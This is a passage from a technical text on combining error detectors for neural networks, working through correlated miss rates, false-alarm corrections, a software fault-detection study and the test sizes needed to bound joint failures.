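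### Letting either detector raise the alarm

An operator can also use both kinds of detector and stop the system when either raises an alarm. As with two programs, the miss rates multiply only if the misses are independent. Two detectors that each miss 40% of the network's errors would together miss 16% of them if their misses were independent, and 40% if they missed exactly the same errors.

False alarms accumulate. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, the pair flags 5% when they flag the same ones, 9.75% when their false alarms are independent and 10% when they never coincide. So the pair should beat a single detector that is allowed the same number of false alarms. The table assumes that each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and that false alarms never coincide:

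| Arrangement | False alarms | Errors missed, independent misses | Errors missed, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Two detectors at 2.5% each | 5% | 28% | 42% |
| One detector | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Two detectors at 5% each | 10% | 16% | 30% |

Using the pair is clearly better than making one detector more sensitive if their misses are independent, but slightly worse if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. If their false alarms also overlap, the pair raises fewer of them than the table assumes and can use looser thresholds.

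The cost grows with the number of detectors. Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*, note that m independent detectors with a false-alarm rate of α produce false alarms at a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^m. For seven detectors at 5%, that is 30%. Their correction first converts each score to a p-value, the share of familiar images that look at least as strange to that detector. It then sorts the m p-values and raises an alarm if, for some k,

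k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × 5%

If only one of seven detectors gives an image a high anomaly score, that score must exceed the scores of about 99.3% of familiar images to flag the image. If all seven scores are high, each need only exceed 95%.

On CIFAR-10, seven networks combined in this way missed 3.8% of unfamiliar images, compared with 11.0% for the best single network, with false alarms still at about 5%. On ImageNet, the gain from combining five networks depended on the type of image. Misses fell from 15.6% to 4.6% on Textures but barely changed on two collections of scenes, going from 49.0% to 48.9% on SUN and from 52.3% to 54.0% on Places. The networks presumably missed many of the same scenes. The ensembles and outlier exposure described earlier also helped with only some unfamiliar images.

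Two checks can also miss fewer faults together than independence predicts. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two railway signalling programs and 36 others tested them. Each program contained eight planted faults. In one program, readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%, but the miss rates for each fault give an estimate of 17.9%. Two readers together would miss 25.3%. In the other program, a reader and a tester would miss 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% that independence predicts.

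The benefit came from readers and testers being weak on different kinds of fault. Readers missed 70% of the faults in the code for train routes through sections of track, while testers missed 29%. Of all other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. These estimates assume that a reader and a tester succeed or fail independently on the same fault, which is reasonable for people who never met but less so for two detectors that read the same network.

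### Recording both outcomes

The only way to know whether a detector fails on different inputs is to count. A basic procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, the detector and its threshold. Run them on inputs that represent the intended use and have known correct answers.
2. For every input, record whether the network was wrong and whether the detector was silent. An alarm that comes too late to act on counts as silence.
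3. Make a separate table of the four possible outcomes for each type of input, such as daylight, night or rain.
4. Within each type, compare the joint failures with the number that independence predicts, which is the number of errors times the share of all inputs on which the detector was silent.
5. Repeat the test after every retraining, since a detector's coverage can fall while the network improves.

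Here is an invented example with 10,000 images:

| Type | Images | Network errors | Silent on errors | Silent on right answers | Joint failures if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 180 | 54 (30%) | 8,379 (95%) | 169 |
| Night | 1,000 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 560 (70%) | 140 |
| All | 10,000 | 380 | 194 (51%) | 8,939 (93%) | 347 |

The detector is useful only by day, even though the bottom row shows far fewer joint failures than independence predicts. At night it raises no alarm on 70% of images whether the network is right or wrong, so random alarms would work equally well. If night images rose from a tenth to half of the total, undetected errors would rise from 1.9% to 7.3% of all images.

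Step 4 compares counts with a prediction because raw agreement is misleading. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will still both be right or both be wrong in 90.5% of cases. Detectors also need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, or the one that raises the most alarms will tend to look best.

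### How many inputs are enough

Suppose that a test of n independent, representative inputs produces no joint failure. If the true rate were p, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show that joint failures occur on fewer than one input in 10,000, a developer needs to test about 30,000 inputs and find no joint failures. If one occurs, the upper bound on the joint failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of inputs tested, and the developer needs about 47,000 inputs to support the same claim.

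Estimating the conditional miss rate requires many network errors. Measuring a rate of about 40% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 errors, and a network that is wrong 1% of the time must process about 37,000 inputs to produce that many.

Testing the two parts separately takes far fewer inputs than testing them together, but it can't reveal whether their failures are correlated. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, about 370 inputs for each part would show that each fails on less than 1%. If the failures were independent, the joint rate would then be below one in 10,000, but the correlation of 0.6 in the earlier calculation made the joint rate 60 times as high.

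The inputs must also be independent of each other. At 30 pictures a second, a camera takes 30,000 in under 17 minutes, all from one drive in one kind of weather. Gottschalk and colleagues count at most one picture per metre driven as independent or, more cautiously, one every ten metres. They estimate that directly proving a sufficiently low rate of fatal accidents would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled pictures.

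The 3/n bound covers rare kinds of input if the test draws from everything that occurs in use, although it limits only how much they add to the average failure rate. It doesn't cover kinds of input that the test could not have included, such as a vehicle that goes on sale next year. If one input in 1,000 is of such a kind, and the network and detector fail together on half of them, this adds five joint failures per 10,000 inputs, which is five times the bound that the developer thought the test had established. Testing another million inputs of the old kinds would not reveal the problem. A joint failure raises no alarm, so to find these failures without waiting for an accident, operators have to label a random sample of the inputs that the detector let through.
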